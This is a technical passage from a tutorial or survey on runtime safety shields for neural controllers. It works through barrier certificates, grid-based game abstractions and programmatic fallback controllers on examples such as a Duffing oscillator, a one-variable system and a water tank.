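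The sum-of-squares test can miss a valid certificate because some non-negative polynomials, such as $x^4y^2 + x^2y^4 - 3x^2y^2 + 1$, aren't sums of squares. The solver also computes with rounded numbers, so it may return a matrix that narrowly fails to be positive semidefinite. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) adds a symbolic check to guard against such rounding errors.

### Covering the initial states

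A single program may be hard to verify from every initial state at once. Zhu and colleagues therefore combine fitting and verification in a loop:

1. Look for an initial state $s_0$ that no stored invariant covers. If there is none, stop.
2. Take all initial states within a distance $r$ of $s_0$, with $r$ at first large enough to include the whole initial set.
3. Fit a program to the network on this region and search for a barrier certificate that proves it safe from there.
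4. If the search succeeds, store the program with its invariant and return to step 1. If it fails, halve $r$ and return to step 2.

Shrinking the region makes the task easier because the program has to imitate the network in fewer situations and $E$ has to be non-positive on fewer states. The invariant often extends well beyond the region it was required to cover, so a few pieces may be enough.

### The Duffing oscillator

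Zhu and colleagues demonstrate the loop on a Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a damped spring that gets stiffer as it stretches. Its state is a position $x$ and a velocity $y$, and the controller applies a push $a$:

$$\dot x = y, \qquad \dot y = -0.6y - x - x^3 + a.$$

The controller should bring the oscillator to rest at the origin. The oscillator may start anywhere in the box $-2.5 \le x \le 2.5$, $-2 \le y \le 2$, and the controller must keep both $x$ and $y$ between $-5$ and $5$. The template is $\theta_1 x + \theta_2 y$, and $E$ has degree 4.

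The first program the loop verifies is $P_1 = 0.39x - 1.41y$. Its invariant is the set where $E_1 \le 0$, with

$$
\begin{aligned}
E_1 ={}& (20.9x^4 + 29.6x^3 + 25.2x^2 - 680) + (2.9x^3 + 20.1x^2 + 39.2x)\,y\\
&+ (1.4x^2 + 11.3x + 53.7)\,y^2 + (0.4x + 1.6)\,y^3.
\end{aligned}
$$

This set does not cover the whole initial box. For example, $E_1$ is about $1129$ at the initial state $(2.249, 2)$. This invariant therefore doesn't prove $P_1$ safe from that state, although $P_1$ may still be safe from there.

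The loop therefore starts again from $(2.249, 2)$ and finds a second program, $P_2 = 0.88x - 2.34y$, with

$$
\begin{aligned}
E_2 ={}& (12.8x^4 - 5.9x^3 + 2.2x^2 - 619) + (0.9x^3 + 4.7x)\,y\\
&+ (40.4 - 1.5x - 0.2x^2)\,y^2 - 0.3\,y^3.
\end{aligned}
$$

At $(2.249, 2)$ this is about $-164$, so the second invariant covers the state that the first one missed. Together they cover the whole initial box, so the loop stops. Both are needed because, of the box's four corners, the first contains only the two on the left and the second only the two on the right.

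These rounded coefficients are good enough for following the example, but a real shield needs the unrounded polynomials. Far from the origin, the small terms lost to rounding matter a great deal, and $E_1$ as written is negative at the unsafe point $(0, -40)$.

The combined program $P$ uses $P_1$ wherever $E_1 \le 0$, and $P_2$ wherever $E_1 > 0$ but $E_2 \le 0$. Let $\varphi$ be the union of the two invariants. To see that $P$ never leaves $\varphi$, take any state in it:

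- If $E_1 \le 0$, then $P$ uses $P_1$, which keeps the system in the first invariant.
- If $E_1 > 0$, then $E_2 \le 0$ and $P$ uses $P_2$, which keeps the system in the second.

Either way the next state is in $\varphi$. The union contains every initial state, and it contains no unsafe state because neither piece does. It is therefore an inductive invariant of $P$. The same argument works for any number of pieces, and Zhu and colleagues use it to prove that the loop's output is safe whenever the loop terminates.

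The second invariant need not be invariant under the combined program $P$. Where the two sets overlap, $P$ uses $P_1$, which might take the system out of the second set. The system would still be in the first set, and $P$ would keep it there permanently.

### The runtime rule and its proof

While the system runs, the network proposes an action $a$ in each state $s$. The shield predicts the next state $f(s,a)$ and outputs

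$$
\begin{cases}
a & \text{if } f(s,a) \in \varphi,\\
P(s) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Such a shield takes very little code. In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) print one that this method produced for a quadcopter. It predicts the next angle and angular velocity, evaluates one fourth-degree polynomial, and replaces the network's command with that of a linear program if the result is positive.

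For the oscillator, suppose the state is $(2.5, 2)$, a corner of the initial box, and one step lasts 0.01 seconds. Here $E_2$ is about $-6.6$. After the step, the position will be 2.52 whatever the controller does, and the velocity will be about $1.807 + 0.01a$. The predicted state stays in $\varphi$ for a positive push of up to about 14. If the network outputs 10, the shield allows it. If the network outputs 20, the shield substitutes $P_2(2.5, 2) = -2.48$, which lowers $E_2$ to about $-26$. At the next step, the shield checks the network's new output in the same way.

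This rule is safe by the same induction as for any controlled invariant set, because the run starts in $\varphi$ and each step keeps it there. If the shield accepts the network's action, the next state is the predicted one, which the shield has checked is in $\varphi$. If the shield rejects it, the system takes the action $P(s)$ instead, and the next state is in $\varphi$ because $P$ always keeps the system there.

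A calculation during the run justifies each action the shield accepts, and the proof completed beforehand justifies every replacement. The shield therefore doesn't have to search for a safe action when it rejects one. It must start inside $\varphi$, because $P$ may be unable to restore safety from other states.

### When there is a disturbance

The first case of the induction assumes that the next state is the predicted one, which may not be true if there is a disturbance. Suppose that a gust can change the oscillator's acceleration by up to 1 in either direction, and that the network proposes a push of 14 at $(2.5, 2)$. The prediction without a gust gives $E_2 \approx -0.4$, so the shield accepts the push. If a full gust then arrives in the same direction as the push, the actual next state has $E_2 \approx 1.2$ and is outside both invariants.

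The oscillator hasn't violated its safety specification at that point, and $P_2$ might well bring it back. But the induction no longer holds, so the proof doesn't rule out a later violation.

To repair the accepted case, the shield must check every next state in the worst-case set $T(s,a)$. The test becomes

$$T(s,a) \subseteq \varphi.$$

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) uses this test in a later programmatic shield, with a set that bounds the environment's worst-case behaviour. In the oscillator example, using this set lowers the largest acceptable push from about 14 to about 13.

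The rejected case also needs fixing, because $P$ must keep the system in $\varphi$ under every disturbance. Prajna and Jadbabaie ensure this in their certificates by requiring the condition on $E$ to hold for every combination of state and disturbance. In a discrete-time system, however, adding "for every disturbance" to the non-increase condition can make it impossible to satisfy.

The oscillator with gusts is such a case. Let $s^*$ be the state where $E$ is lowest. From $s^*$, gusts of different strengths lead to next states that form a short segment, with the same position and slightly different velocities. If $E$ may not rise, it must equal its minimum on the whole segment. A polynomial that is constant on a segment is constant on the entire line containing it. That line includes unsafe states with velocities above 5, where $E$ must be positive, but $E$ must be non-positive at $s^*$,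 so no polynomial works, however small the gusts are. In continuous time, the condition holds automatically at the lowest point of $E$ because the slope of $E$ is zero there.

The weaker invariant condition avoids the problem in discrete time, and the version with a factor $\lambda < 1$ can too. If the lowest value of $E$ is $-600$, then $\lambda = 1/2$ allows the next value to be as high as $-300$, so a gust can raise $E$ somewhat without violating the condition. Both cases of the induction hold again once the verifier has proved such a condition for every disturbance and the shield checks every possible next state.

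### When the search fails

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their loop may never terminate. Every smaller region still contains $s_0$, so if the verifier can't prove any program safe from $s_0$ itself, halving the region around $s_0$ doesn't help, and in practice someone has to stop the search.

Such a failure doesn't show that the system is unsafe. The random search may have produced a bad program, the template may be too simple, or the polynomial's degree may be too low. A search for quadratic certificates would fail on the one-variable system above, even though that system is safe. In the safety game, by contrast, deleting the initial state proves that no controller can guarantee safety in the finite model.

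The gap comes from restricting the form of the certificate. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves that when the barrier function can take any form, a system is safe if and only if one exists. One direction is the safety proof given above. For the other, let $E$ be $-1$ on every reachable state and $1$ on every other state. If the system is safe, $E$ meets all three conditions, but it is useless in practice because computing it requires knowing exactly which states are reachable.

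Raising the degree of the polynomial often helps, but there are safe systems for which no degree is high enough. Fijalkow, Ohlmann and colleagues (2017), in *Semialgebraic Invariant Synthesis for the Kannan-Lipton Orbit Problem*, give the example of a point that moves around a circle by the rotation

$$A = \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The angle of this rotation is an irrational multiple of $\pi$, so the point never returns to a place it has visited. Suppose it starts at $(1, 0)$ and the only unsafe state is $(-1, 0)$. The point comes arbitrarily close to the unsafe state but never reaches it, because if it did, the same number of steps again would bring it back to $(1, 0)$.

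Any invariant described by polynomial inequalities meets the circle in finitely many arcs and isolated points. It contains infinitely many points of the run, so it must contain an arc. Repeated rotation carries that arc over the entire circle, including $(-1, 0)$. The invariant therefore contains the unsafe state and cannot be used to prove safety.

Fijalkow and colleagues show that such cases are very rare among linear systems with a single starting point and a single target, and give an algorithm that decides whether such an invariant exists. The rotating point's safety is also fragile, since a tiny disturbance could push it onto the target. *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017) proves that every ordinary differential equation that is robustly safe, meaning safe with some margin, has a barrier certificate.

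The certificate may still be far too long to find. *One Polynomial Field for Every Euler Step and the Flow* (Bournez, 2026) constructs a family of robust systems in which every safe member has a polynomial certificate. If those certificates were always reasonably short, every problem solvable with a modest amount of memory would have solutions with short, easily checked proofs. NP would then equal PSPACE, which most theorists think is false. For a fixed number of variables and a fixed maximum degree, an algorithm can decide whether a certificate exists, but if none does, a polynomial of higher degree might still work.

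## Proofs: what abstraction costs, shown on one system shielded both ways

The tank's shield used whole litres and the oscillator's used real numbers, so the two examples don't show how much permissiveness each construction gives up. To compare them fairly, we shield one system both ways below. It has a single state variable, and we can compute its largest controlled invariant set with simple arithmetic and measure every shield against it.

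### The best any shield can do

The state is a real number $x$, and one step takes it to

$$x' = 1.2x + u + d, \qquad |u| \le 1, \quad |d| \le 0.1.$$

Without control or disturbance, $x$ moves 20% further from zero at every step. The controller applies $u$ to counter this, and $d$ is the disturbance. The system is safe as long as $|x| \le 6$.

For positive $x$, the strongest correction is $u = -1$ and the worst disturbance is $d = 0.1$, which together give $x' = 1.2x - 0.9$. This is at most $x$ exactly when $x \le 4.5$. If $x = 4.5 + e$ with $e > 0$, the next state can be $4.5 + 1.2e$, so the excess $e$ can grow by 20% a step even under the strongest correction. From $x = 5$, the disturbance can push the system past 6 in seven steps.

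From any $x$ between 0 and 4.5, $u = -1$ leads to a state between $-1.1$ and $4.5$. The mirror image holds for negative $x$, so the largest controlled invariant set is $|x| \le 4.5$.

The deletion algorithm for safety games always terminates on a finite model, but it would never finish on the real numbers here. Starting from $|x| \le 6$, its first round would leave $|x| \le 5.75$ and its second about $|x| \le 5.54$. Each round divides the distance to 4.5 by 1.2, so the distance never reaches zero. Li and Liu (2016) name this failure to terminate as a main obstacle to computing such sets exactly, even for linear systems, in *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems*.

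### What makes a grid sound

A grid divides the range from $-6$ to $6$ into cells such as $[3, 4)$, which contains 3 but not 4. With half-open cells, every state on the grid lies in exactly one cell. The cells are the states of the game. Under action $a$, the environment may move from cell $C$ to cell $C'$ whenever

$$1.2x + a + d \in C' \quad \text{for some } x \in C \text{ and some } |d| \le 0.1.$$

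The successors of a cell must therefore cover every state that the system can reach from any point in it. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, give the general form of this condition. Let $H(x)$ be the cell that contains $x$, and let $\hat T(C,a)$ be the set of successors of $C$ in the game. In the compact version that *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) uses, every action in the game must also be available in the real system, and

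$$H(T(x,a)) \subseteq \hat T(H(x), a).$$

Every real step then has a matching move in the game. A strategy that keeps the game in winning cells forever also keeps the real system in them, and it needs only the current cell as input. Reissig and colleagues also prove a converse, that this condition must hold if every controller designed on the abstraction is to behave on the real system only in ways the abstraction predicts.

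The condition is an inclusion, so extra successors that never occur in reality are allowed. They may reduce the number of cells the controller wins, but the cells it still wins are safe. Leaving actions out of the game is similarly sound because it only removes options from the controller.

Leaving out a successor can invalidate the proof. Suppose a designer checks only the left end of each cell and ignores the disturbance. From $x = 5$, the action $-1$ leads to 5, so the controller would seem able to stay in $[5, 6)$ forever. But the same action takes the system from 5.9 to 6.08, which is unsafe.

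Reissig and colleagues find a cell's successors by simulating one step from its centre and drawing a box around the result, large enough to contain every state reachable in that step from the rest of the cell. In this system, a cell with centre $c$ and half-width $r$ leads to a box with centre $1.2c + a$ and half-width $1.2r + 0.1$. This box is exact, but for nonlinear systems the box is usually too large, which adds spurious successors. Smaller cells reduce the error, as does splitting a cell into pieces for this calculation alone, which leaves the game the same size.

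### Solving the game with 12 cells and with 24

Let the controller choose from three actions, $-1$, $0$ and $1$, and let every state outside the grid count as unsafe. The second assumption excludes $x = 6$, which the specification permits, but the controller could not stay safe from there anyway.

The table shows what happens near the upper limit under $u = -1$, the best of the three actions there. Each range includes its lower end but not its upper end.

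| Cell width | Cell | States that may follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $[5, 6)$ | 4.9 to 6.3 | Deleted in round 1, may leave the grid |
| 1 | $[4, 5)$ | 3.7 to 5.1 | Deleted in round 2, may enter $[5, 6)$ |
| 1 | $[3, 4)$ | 2.5 to 3.9 | Winning |
| 0.5 | $[5.5, 6)$ | 5.5 to 6.3 | Deleted in round 1, may leave the grid |
| 0.5 | $[5, 5.5)$ | 4.9 to 5.7 | Deleted in round 2, may enter $[5.5, 6)$ |
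| 0.5 | $[4.5, 5)$ | 4.3 to 5.1 | Deleted in round 3, may enter $[5, 5.5)$ |
| 0.5 | $[4, 4.5)$ | 3.7 to 4.5 | Winning |

The negative side loses the mirror-image cells in the same rounds. With cells of width 1, the controller wins 8 of the 12 cells, and these 8 cover $-4$ to $4$. With cells of width 0.5, it wins 18 of the 24, and these cover $-4.5$ to $4.5$. The finer grid recovers all of the largest controlled invariant set except the point 4.5.

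The coarse grid cannot count the states from 4 to 4.5 as safe because they share the cell $[4, 5)$ with states such as $x = 4.9$, from which no action is safe in the long run. A shield based on this grid distinguishes only between cells, so it can allow an action only if that action is safe from every state in the cell.

The finer grid succeeds partly by luck, because one of its lines falls exactly on 4.5. In general, the winning region of this game extends to the last grid line at or below 4.5. It reaches only 4.4 with 30 cells of width 0.4, which is worse than with 24 cells, and 4 with six cells of width 2, the same as with 12. The result also depends on the cells being half-open, because if they included both ends, the state 4.5 would also belong to the losing cell above it, and the winning region of the 24-cell game would extend only from $-4$ to $4$.

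With two cells of width 6, the winning region is empty, since $u = -1$ may lead from $[0, 6)$ to states up to 6.3. Li and Liu warn that spurious transitions can have this effect. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* that the real system may have a safe strategy even when the grid has none.

Refining the grid does eventually help. A grid of width $w$ loses less than $w$ on each side here, unless the cells are so wide that the game loses everything. *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis* (2018) proves more generally that, under a regularity assumption, for any two different bounds on the disturbance, some finite model allows every behavior possible under the smaller bound and only behaviors possible under the larger. Raising the bound on $d$ from 0.1 to 0.11 shrinks the largest controlled invariant set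 only from 4.5 to 4.45, so a suitable finite model should recover nearly all of it, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will be small.

### Certifying two linear programs

The programmatic shields use programs of the form $P(x) = -Kx$, where $K$ is the gain. As with the oscillator, the disturbance rules out the strict non-increase condition, so the certificate must meet the weaker invariant condition for every $d$. With $E(x) = x^2 - c^2$, the invariant is the interval $|x| \le c$.

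A valid $c$ has to pass two checks. The program must not ask for more than $|u| = 1$ inside the interval, so $Kc \le 1$. The system must also stay inside. Under the program $x' = (1.2 - K)x + d$, so for gains up to 1.2 this means $(1.2 - K)c + 0.1 \le c$. For gains between 0.2 and 1.2, the two checks together give

$$\frac{0.1}{K - 0.2} \ \le\ c\ \le\ \frac{1}{K}.$$

For $K = 0.5$, the largest valid $c$ is 2. The program steers the state towards zero, and from $x = 2$ the next state is at most 1.5. Beyond 2, however, the program outputs a stronger control action than the controller can deliver, so the proof does not extend to larger $c$.

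For $K = 2/9$, both limits equal 4.5. At $x = 4.5$, the program outputs $-1$, which is the only action that works there, and the next state is at most $\tfrac{44}{45} \times 4.5 + 0.1 = 4.5$. This certificate also meets the version of the condition with a factor $\lambda$. Since

$$|x'| \le \tfrac{44}{45}|x| + \tfrac{1}{45} \times 4.5,$$

and the square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares, $E(x') \le \tfrac{44}{45}E(x)$.

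The gentler program therefore gives the more permissive shield, but its gain cannot be any lower. With any gain below $2/9$, the lower limit on $c$ exceeds the upper limit, so no such interval works.

The first program's linear form is more at fault than its gain. If the program output $-1$ or $1$ whenever the formula gave a value outside $[-1, 1]$, it would also keep the system within $|x| \le 4.5$. But it would then no longer be a single linear formula, so the template excludes it.

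Zhu and colleagues' loop might not find the better program, because it stops once it has covered the initial states. If the system always starts with $|x| \le 2$, the first program covers every initial state, so the loop never searches for a larger invariant.

### One action, four shields

Suppose the system is at $x = 3$ and the policy proposes $u = 0.5$. The next state will be between 4.0 and 4.2, from which the controller can still keep the system safe. Every command up to 0.8 is safe at $x = 3$, because $3.6 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 4.5$, so a maximally permissive shield would accept the proposal.

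| Shield | Certified states | Response to $u = 0.5$ at $x = 3$ | Largest command allowed at $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game, 12 cells | $-4$ to $4$ | Rejects | $-1$ |
| Game, 24 cells | $-4.5$ to $4.5$ | Rejects | $0$ |
| Program, gain 0.5 | $-2$ to $2$ | No guarantee, state not certified | None |
| Program, gain 2/9 | $-4.5$ to $4.5$ | Accepts | $0.8$ |

Both games reject $u = 0.5$ because it isn't one of their three actions. Even if it were added, the 24-cell game would still reject it from the cell $[3, 3.5)$, because the system might be at 3.49 instead of 3 and the next state could be as high as 4.8. The 48-cell game would accept 0.5 if its list contained it, since its cells are 0.25 wide and every next state from $[3, 3.25)$ is below 4.5.

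A designer can also let one action in the game stand for a range of commands. The successors must then cover every command in the range as well as every state in the cell. With well-chosen ranges, the 24-cell game could allow every command up to 0.2 at $x = 3$. Its actual limit is 0, which is 0.8 below the true limit. The short list of actions accounts for 0.2 of that gap, and the width of the cell accounts for the other 0.6. In the 12-cell game, cell width accounts for nearly all of the gap, because even with ideal ranges the game could allow nothing above $-0.9$.

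The shield with gain 0.5 can't evaluate the proposal, because $x = 3$ lies outside its invariant. A run that starts within $|x| \le 2$ never reaches that state. If the system were at 3 anyway, the predicted states would be outside the invariant, and the shield would call its fallback program, which would output the impossible action $-1.5$.

The shield with gain $2/9$ accepts exactly the commands that a maximally permissive shield would accept. Its invariant is the largest controlled invariant set, and it checks the actual state and command without rounding either.

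### Where the permissiveness goes

A shield computed from a game loses permissiveness because the game groups states into cells and allows only a finite list of actions. The designer can reduce both losses by refining the grid and lengthening the list, which takes computing power but little insight into the system. A programmatic shield loses permissiveness because it is built around a particular program and its invariant can take only certain shapes. More computation reduces these losses only if the search also considers better programs or richer shapes.

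Restricting the invariant to a quadratic lost nothing in this example, because the largest controlled invariant set is an interval and a quadratic can describe any interval. With two independent copies of the system, the largest set is a square with sides of length 9. A bounded invariant described by one quadratic is an ellipse, which can fill at most $\pi/4$ of that square, or about 79%. A grid of square cells of width 0.5 covers all of the square except two of its edges. Polynomials of higher degree can cover more of the corners. In one of Zhu and colleagues' pendulum tests, raising the degree from 4 to 8 cut the number of interventions by about a quarter.

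On other systems, a polynomial certificate works better than a grid. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, a point circles a disc-shaped obstacle centred at the origin. Its distance from the origin never changes, so every run that starts outside the disc is safe. But with a grid of 16 square cells, every cell is eventually marked unsafe, because each contains some state that leads to a cell already marked. A quadratic certificate avoids this problem. If $\rho$ is slightly larger than the disc's radius, $E = \rho^2 - x^2 - y^2$ is positive on the disc and constant along each run, so a run that starts where $E \le 0$ never reaches the disc. Brorholt and colleagues fix the grid by describing each point by its angle and its distance from the origin. The grid lines then follow the circles, and only the cells that touch the obstacle are marked unsafe.

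### Are finite abstractions too coarse or too large?

Zhu and colleagues justify the programmatic construction partly by criticizing finite abstraction. They argue that finite models of complex systems are typically too coarse to be useful or have too many states to analyse, and that automated tools often take hours even for simple systems with four variables. They cite earlier work for this, and their experiments include no grid-based shield.

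In the one-variable system, a grid can be too coarse. A two-cell grid certifies none of the range that the controller could hold, and a 12-cell grid misses a ninth of it, but 24 cells are enough to recover the whole range. A poor choice of program can lose more than a coarse grid. The program with gain 0.5 certifies only four ninths of the range, whereas a four-cell grid certifies two thirds of it, from $-3$ to $3$.

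The example can't show whether finite models are too large, because their size depends mainly on the number of variables. At 24 cells per variable, four variables need 331,776 cells. Brorholt and colleagues, who build grids themselves, agree with Zhu and colleagues on this point. They write in their 2024 paper that a coarse grid is rarely sufficient and a fine one is typically infeasible to compute. Even two variables can be hard when the motion includes sudden jumps. For a bouncing ball, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, found no provably safe strategy with about 900,000 cells, and needed 41 hours to find one with 3.6 million.

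Such failures depend on both the number of cells and how well they fit the motion. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the user some control over that fit by letting them set the cell width separately for each variable and shift the whole grid. In the one-variable system, shifting the grid can make extra cells unnecessary. Nine cells of width 1 with lines at $-4.5, -3.5, \dots, 4.5$ give the same winning range as the 24-cell grid, because $u = -1$ leads from the top cell $[3.5, 4.5)$ only to states from 3.1 up to 4.5. To place the lines there, however, the designer must already know or guess where the largest controlled invariant set ends.

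## Proofs: which specifications each kind of shield can enforce

The last example used the rule $|x| \le 6$, which both constructions can enforce because it only forbids some states. Other rules depend on what happened earlier, such as the tank's rule that the valve must keep each setting for three seconds. Still others require that something happens eventually. As first published, the two constructions can enforce different sets of these rules.

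### Three classes of rule

The simplest rules forbid a set of states. For example, the tank must never be empty or full, and a shield can check this from the current level alone.

A rule about history is harder to check because the current state may not show whether the system has broken it. For example, closing the valve at 60 litres breaks the rule if the valve opened one second earlier, but not if it opened ten seconds earlier. The rule is still a safety specification because any violation can be detected when the valve changes position.

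An "eventually" rule requires something to happen but sets no deadline. If the valve must open at some point, no finite run breaks the rule, because the valve might still open in the next second.

| Kind of rule | Example for the tank | Basic automata-based shield | Basic programmatic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids states | Never empty or full | Yes | Yes |
| Depends on history | Keep each valve setting for three seconds | Yes | Only if the state records the history |
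| Eventually | The valve must open at some point | No | No |

Zhu and colleagues' construction takes a set of unsafe states as its specification, which explains the condition in the second row. Many practical rules combine safety and progress requirements. For example, a rule might require that the heater stay off until the tank holds 20 litres, which is a safety requirement, and that the tank eventually reach that level, which is a progress requirement. Every LTL specification can be split into these two parts. A shield can enforce the safety part by blocking actions, but it needs another method for the progress part.

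### Why blocking is not enough for "eventually"

Suppose the tank holds 50 litres, the valve is closed, nobody is drawing water, and a rule requires the valve to open eventually. A policy that keeps it closed forever breaks the rule, but a shield that blocks only dangerous actions would never block "closed", because the valve can still open one second later. Only an infinite sequence of "closed" actions violates the rule. A programmatic shield has the same problem. Its fallback program acts only when a proposed action could take the system out of the invariant, and a tank that stays at 50 litres never leaves the invariant.

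A designer can turn the rule into a safety specification by adding a deadline, such as 60 seconds. The automaton counts seconds, and the shield blocks "closed" when the time runs out. This guarantees that the valve opens, but it overrules a policy that would have opened it after 61 seconds. Any deadline can be replaced by a longer one that allows more behavior, so the original rule has no maximally permissive shield.

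*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) changes the probabilities of actions instead of only blocking them. Its shield needs a finite model and a stochastic policy. The method solves a game to find which actions are unsafe, which ones the policy may use only finitely often, and which groups of actions it must keep using if the opportunity keeps arising. The shield sets the probability of an unsafe action to zero and lowers that of a restricted action each time the policy uses it. For each required group, it counts the opportunities missed since the policy last used the group, multiplies this count by an enforcement parameter $\gamma$, and adds the result to the probabilities of the group's actions. It then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one and removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold $\theta$.

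With $\gamma = 0.1$, $\theta = 0.05$ and a policy that almost never opens the valve, opening the valve and keeping it closed are about equally likely after 10 missed opportunities. After about 190, the probability of keeping it closed has fallen to the threshold $\theta$, and the valve must open.

Anand and colleagues prove that this shield enforces the whole specification from any state where that is possible. They also prove that it can interfere very little in the short run. For any history length and any tolerance, $\gamma$ and $\theta$ can be chosen so that the shield lowers the probability of every acceptable history of that length by less than the tolerance. However, a small $\gamma$ makes the wait longer.

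Programs over real numbers or integers need a different kind of proof for progress, based on a ranking function. This is a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches its goal and cannot fall for ever. In *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, Maderbacher and Bloem (2025) construct programs together with an invariant and a ranking function. In their example, a robot on a track must visit both ends again and again while the wind pushes it up to one position per step in either direction. They assume that the wind does not always blow the same way. The program remembers which end is the current target and moves towards it, but waits when a tailwind would carry it too far. The distance to the target never grows, and it shrinks whenever the wind isn't blowing against the robot, so the robot always arrives. This program is a complete controller, not a shield, but a shield could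 switch to such a program once a policy had gone too long without progress.

### Giving a program memory

A programmatic shield can enforce a rule about history if its state includes the state of the safety automaton. Let $q$ be the automaton's state and $s$ the system's. The fallback program $P(q,s)$ now depends on both, and the proof uses a separate function $E_q$ for each safe automaton state $q$. These functions must meet two conditions:

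- $E_{q_0}(s) \le 0$ for every initial state $s$, where $q_0$ is the automaton's initial state.
- If $E_q(s) \le 0$, then for every $s'$ that may follow under the action $P(q,s)$, the automaton's next state $q'$ is safe and $E_{q'}(s') \le 0$.

By induction, the automaton never reaches its error state while the program is in control. For a fixed $\lambda$, the stronger condition $E_{q'}(s') \le \lambda E_q(s)$ is still linear in the unknown coefficients, so the search can still use a sum-of-squares solver, which looks for all the polynomials at once.

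The tank's automaton has six safe states, so its proof needs six intervals of water levels. The table gives two valid proofs for the program that switches the valve at 50 litres.

| Valve | Narrow intervals (litres) | Wide intervals (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, free to change | 47 to 56 | above 0, below 100 |
| Opened 1 second ago | 47 to 52 | above 0, below 96 |
| Opened 2 seconds ago | 47 to 54 | above 0, below 98 |
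| Open, free to change | 47 to 56 | above 0, below 100 |
| Closed 1 second ago | 49 to 56 | above 2, below 100 |
| Closed 2 seconds ago | 48 to 56 | above 1, below 100 |

The narrow intervals refine the range from 47 to 56 litres found earlier for this program. The program opens the valve only when the level is below 50 litres, so the level is below 52 after one second and below 54 after two. It closes the valve only at 50 litres or more, so the level is at least 49 after one second and at least 48 after two.

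A single interval could not work for all six stages. If the level were at the top of that interval one second after the valve opened, the valve would have to stay open and the level could rise above the interval.

The shield accepts a proposed action if every possible next level lies in the interval for the valve's next stage. It rejects a valve change that comes too early, whatever the level. The wide intervals make up the largest controlled invariant set of the real tank, so a shield that uses them is maximally permissive. It allows the policy to close the valve at 3.5 litres, which the automata-based shield blocked.

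Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Lamperski (2014) combine the two tools differently in *Automata Theory Meets Barrier Certificates*. They build an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that break the rule, list its paths to an accepting state, and cut each path into overlapping stretches of three states. No run breaks the rule if every path contains at least one stretch that a barrier certificate shows the system cannot follow.

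Their example is a system with two variables and four marked regions, numbered 0 to 3. Once the system has visited region 2, it must never reach region 3. If it starts in region 0, it must visit region 1 before region 2. Two certificates would be enough to rule out all three of the automaton's paths to a violation. One would show that no trajectory from region 0 reaches region 2 without entering region 1, and the other would show that no trajectory from region 2 reaches region 3.

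This approach may need fewer certificates than the automaton has states, and each has to hold only in part of the state space. But it verifies a finished system and supplies no fallback program. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues also work in continuous time and leave out the "next" operator, so their method could not handle the tank's three-second rule as written.

### Giving a game real numbers

Games can be extended in the opposite direction. LTL modulo theories replaces the true-or-false propositions of LTL with constraints from a mathematical theory, such as the arithmetic of integers. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, give an example in which the environment picks an integer $x$ at each step and the controller answers with an integer $y$. The specification is

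$$G\big((x < 10) \rightarrow X(y > 9)\big) \ \wedge\ G\big((x \ge 10) \rightarrow (y \le x)\big).$$

A controller can meet it by always answering 10.

To find a shield, Rodríguez and colleagues first translate the specification into ordinary LTL. Replacing each constraint with a true-or-false variable is not enough, because the variables for $x < 10$, $y > 9$ and $y \le x$ could all be true at once, which is impossible for integers. The translation therefore adds a formula that records, for each $x$, which combinations of truth values some choice of $y$ can produce. In this example, the values of $x$ fall into only three cases.

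| Environment's choice | Ranges the controller can choose from |
|---|---|
| $x < 9$ | $y \le x$, or $x < y \le 9$, or $y \ge 10$ |
| $x = 9$ | $y \le 9$, or $y \ge 10$ |
| $x \ge 10$ | $y \le 9$, or $10 \le y \le x$, or $y > x$ |

This leaves a finite game in which the environment has three moves and the controller has two or three replies to each. The translated specification is realizable exactly when the original one is, and an ordinary solver can compute the winning region.

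At runtime, the shield finds the row that contains $x$ and the range that contains the proposed $y$. If the winning region allows that range, $y$ passes unchanged. Otherwise the shield chooses an allowed range, and an arithmetic solver finds a number in it. Suppose the environment sets $x$ to 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10 in turn, and the policy proposes 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11 for $y$. The first four proposals pass. At the fifth step, $y$ must be above 9 because the previous $x$ was 5, and at most 10 because $x$ is now 10, so the shield replaces 11 with 10.

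The solver can also look for the safe number closest to the policy's proposal. Rodríguez and colleagues tested their shields on 13 specifications from earlier work by Wu and colleagues. Producing a numeric output took 0.16 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.56 milliseconds for the earlier method. Finding the closest safe number raised the average to 0.17 milliseconds.

This method divides the numbers only where the constraints in the specification require it, whereas a grid uses cells of fixed width. A designer can still merge cases to make the game smaller, but the shield may then be stricter than necessary. If it treats every $x$ below 9 like $x = 9$, it remains sound, but the controller can no longer choose $y$ in the range $x < y \le 9$. With $x = 0$, the shield then rejects $y = 2$, which the specification may well allow.

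A more serious limit is that every constraint in the example compares numbers from the same step, and only true-or-false facts carry over to the next. In a physical system, numbers carry over too. The tank's next level, for example, depends on its present level.

### Continuous actions and rules with memory

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this limit for robots. They call a shield proper if it can always find an action that meets the specification $\varphi$, whatever the observation $o$ and the shield's memory $h$:

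$$\text{for every } o \text{ and } h \text{ there is an action } a \text{ such that } \varphi(a, o, h) \text{ holds.}$$

A program checks this realizability condition before anyone deploys the shield.

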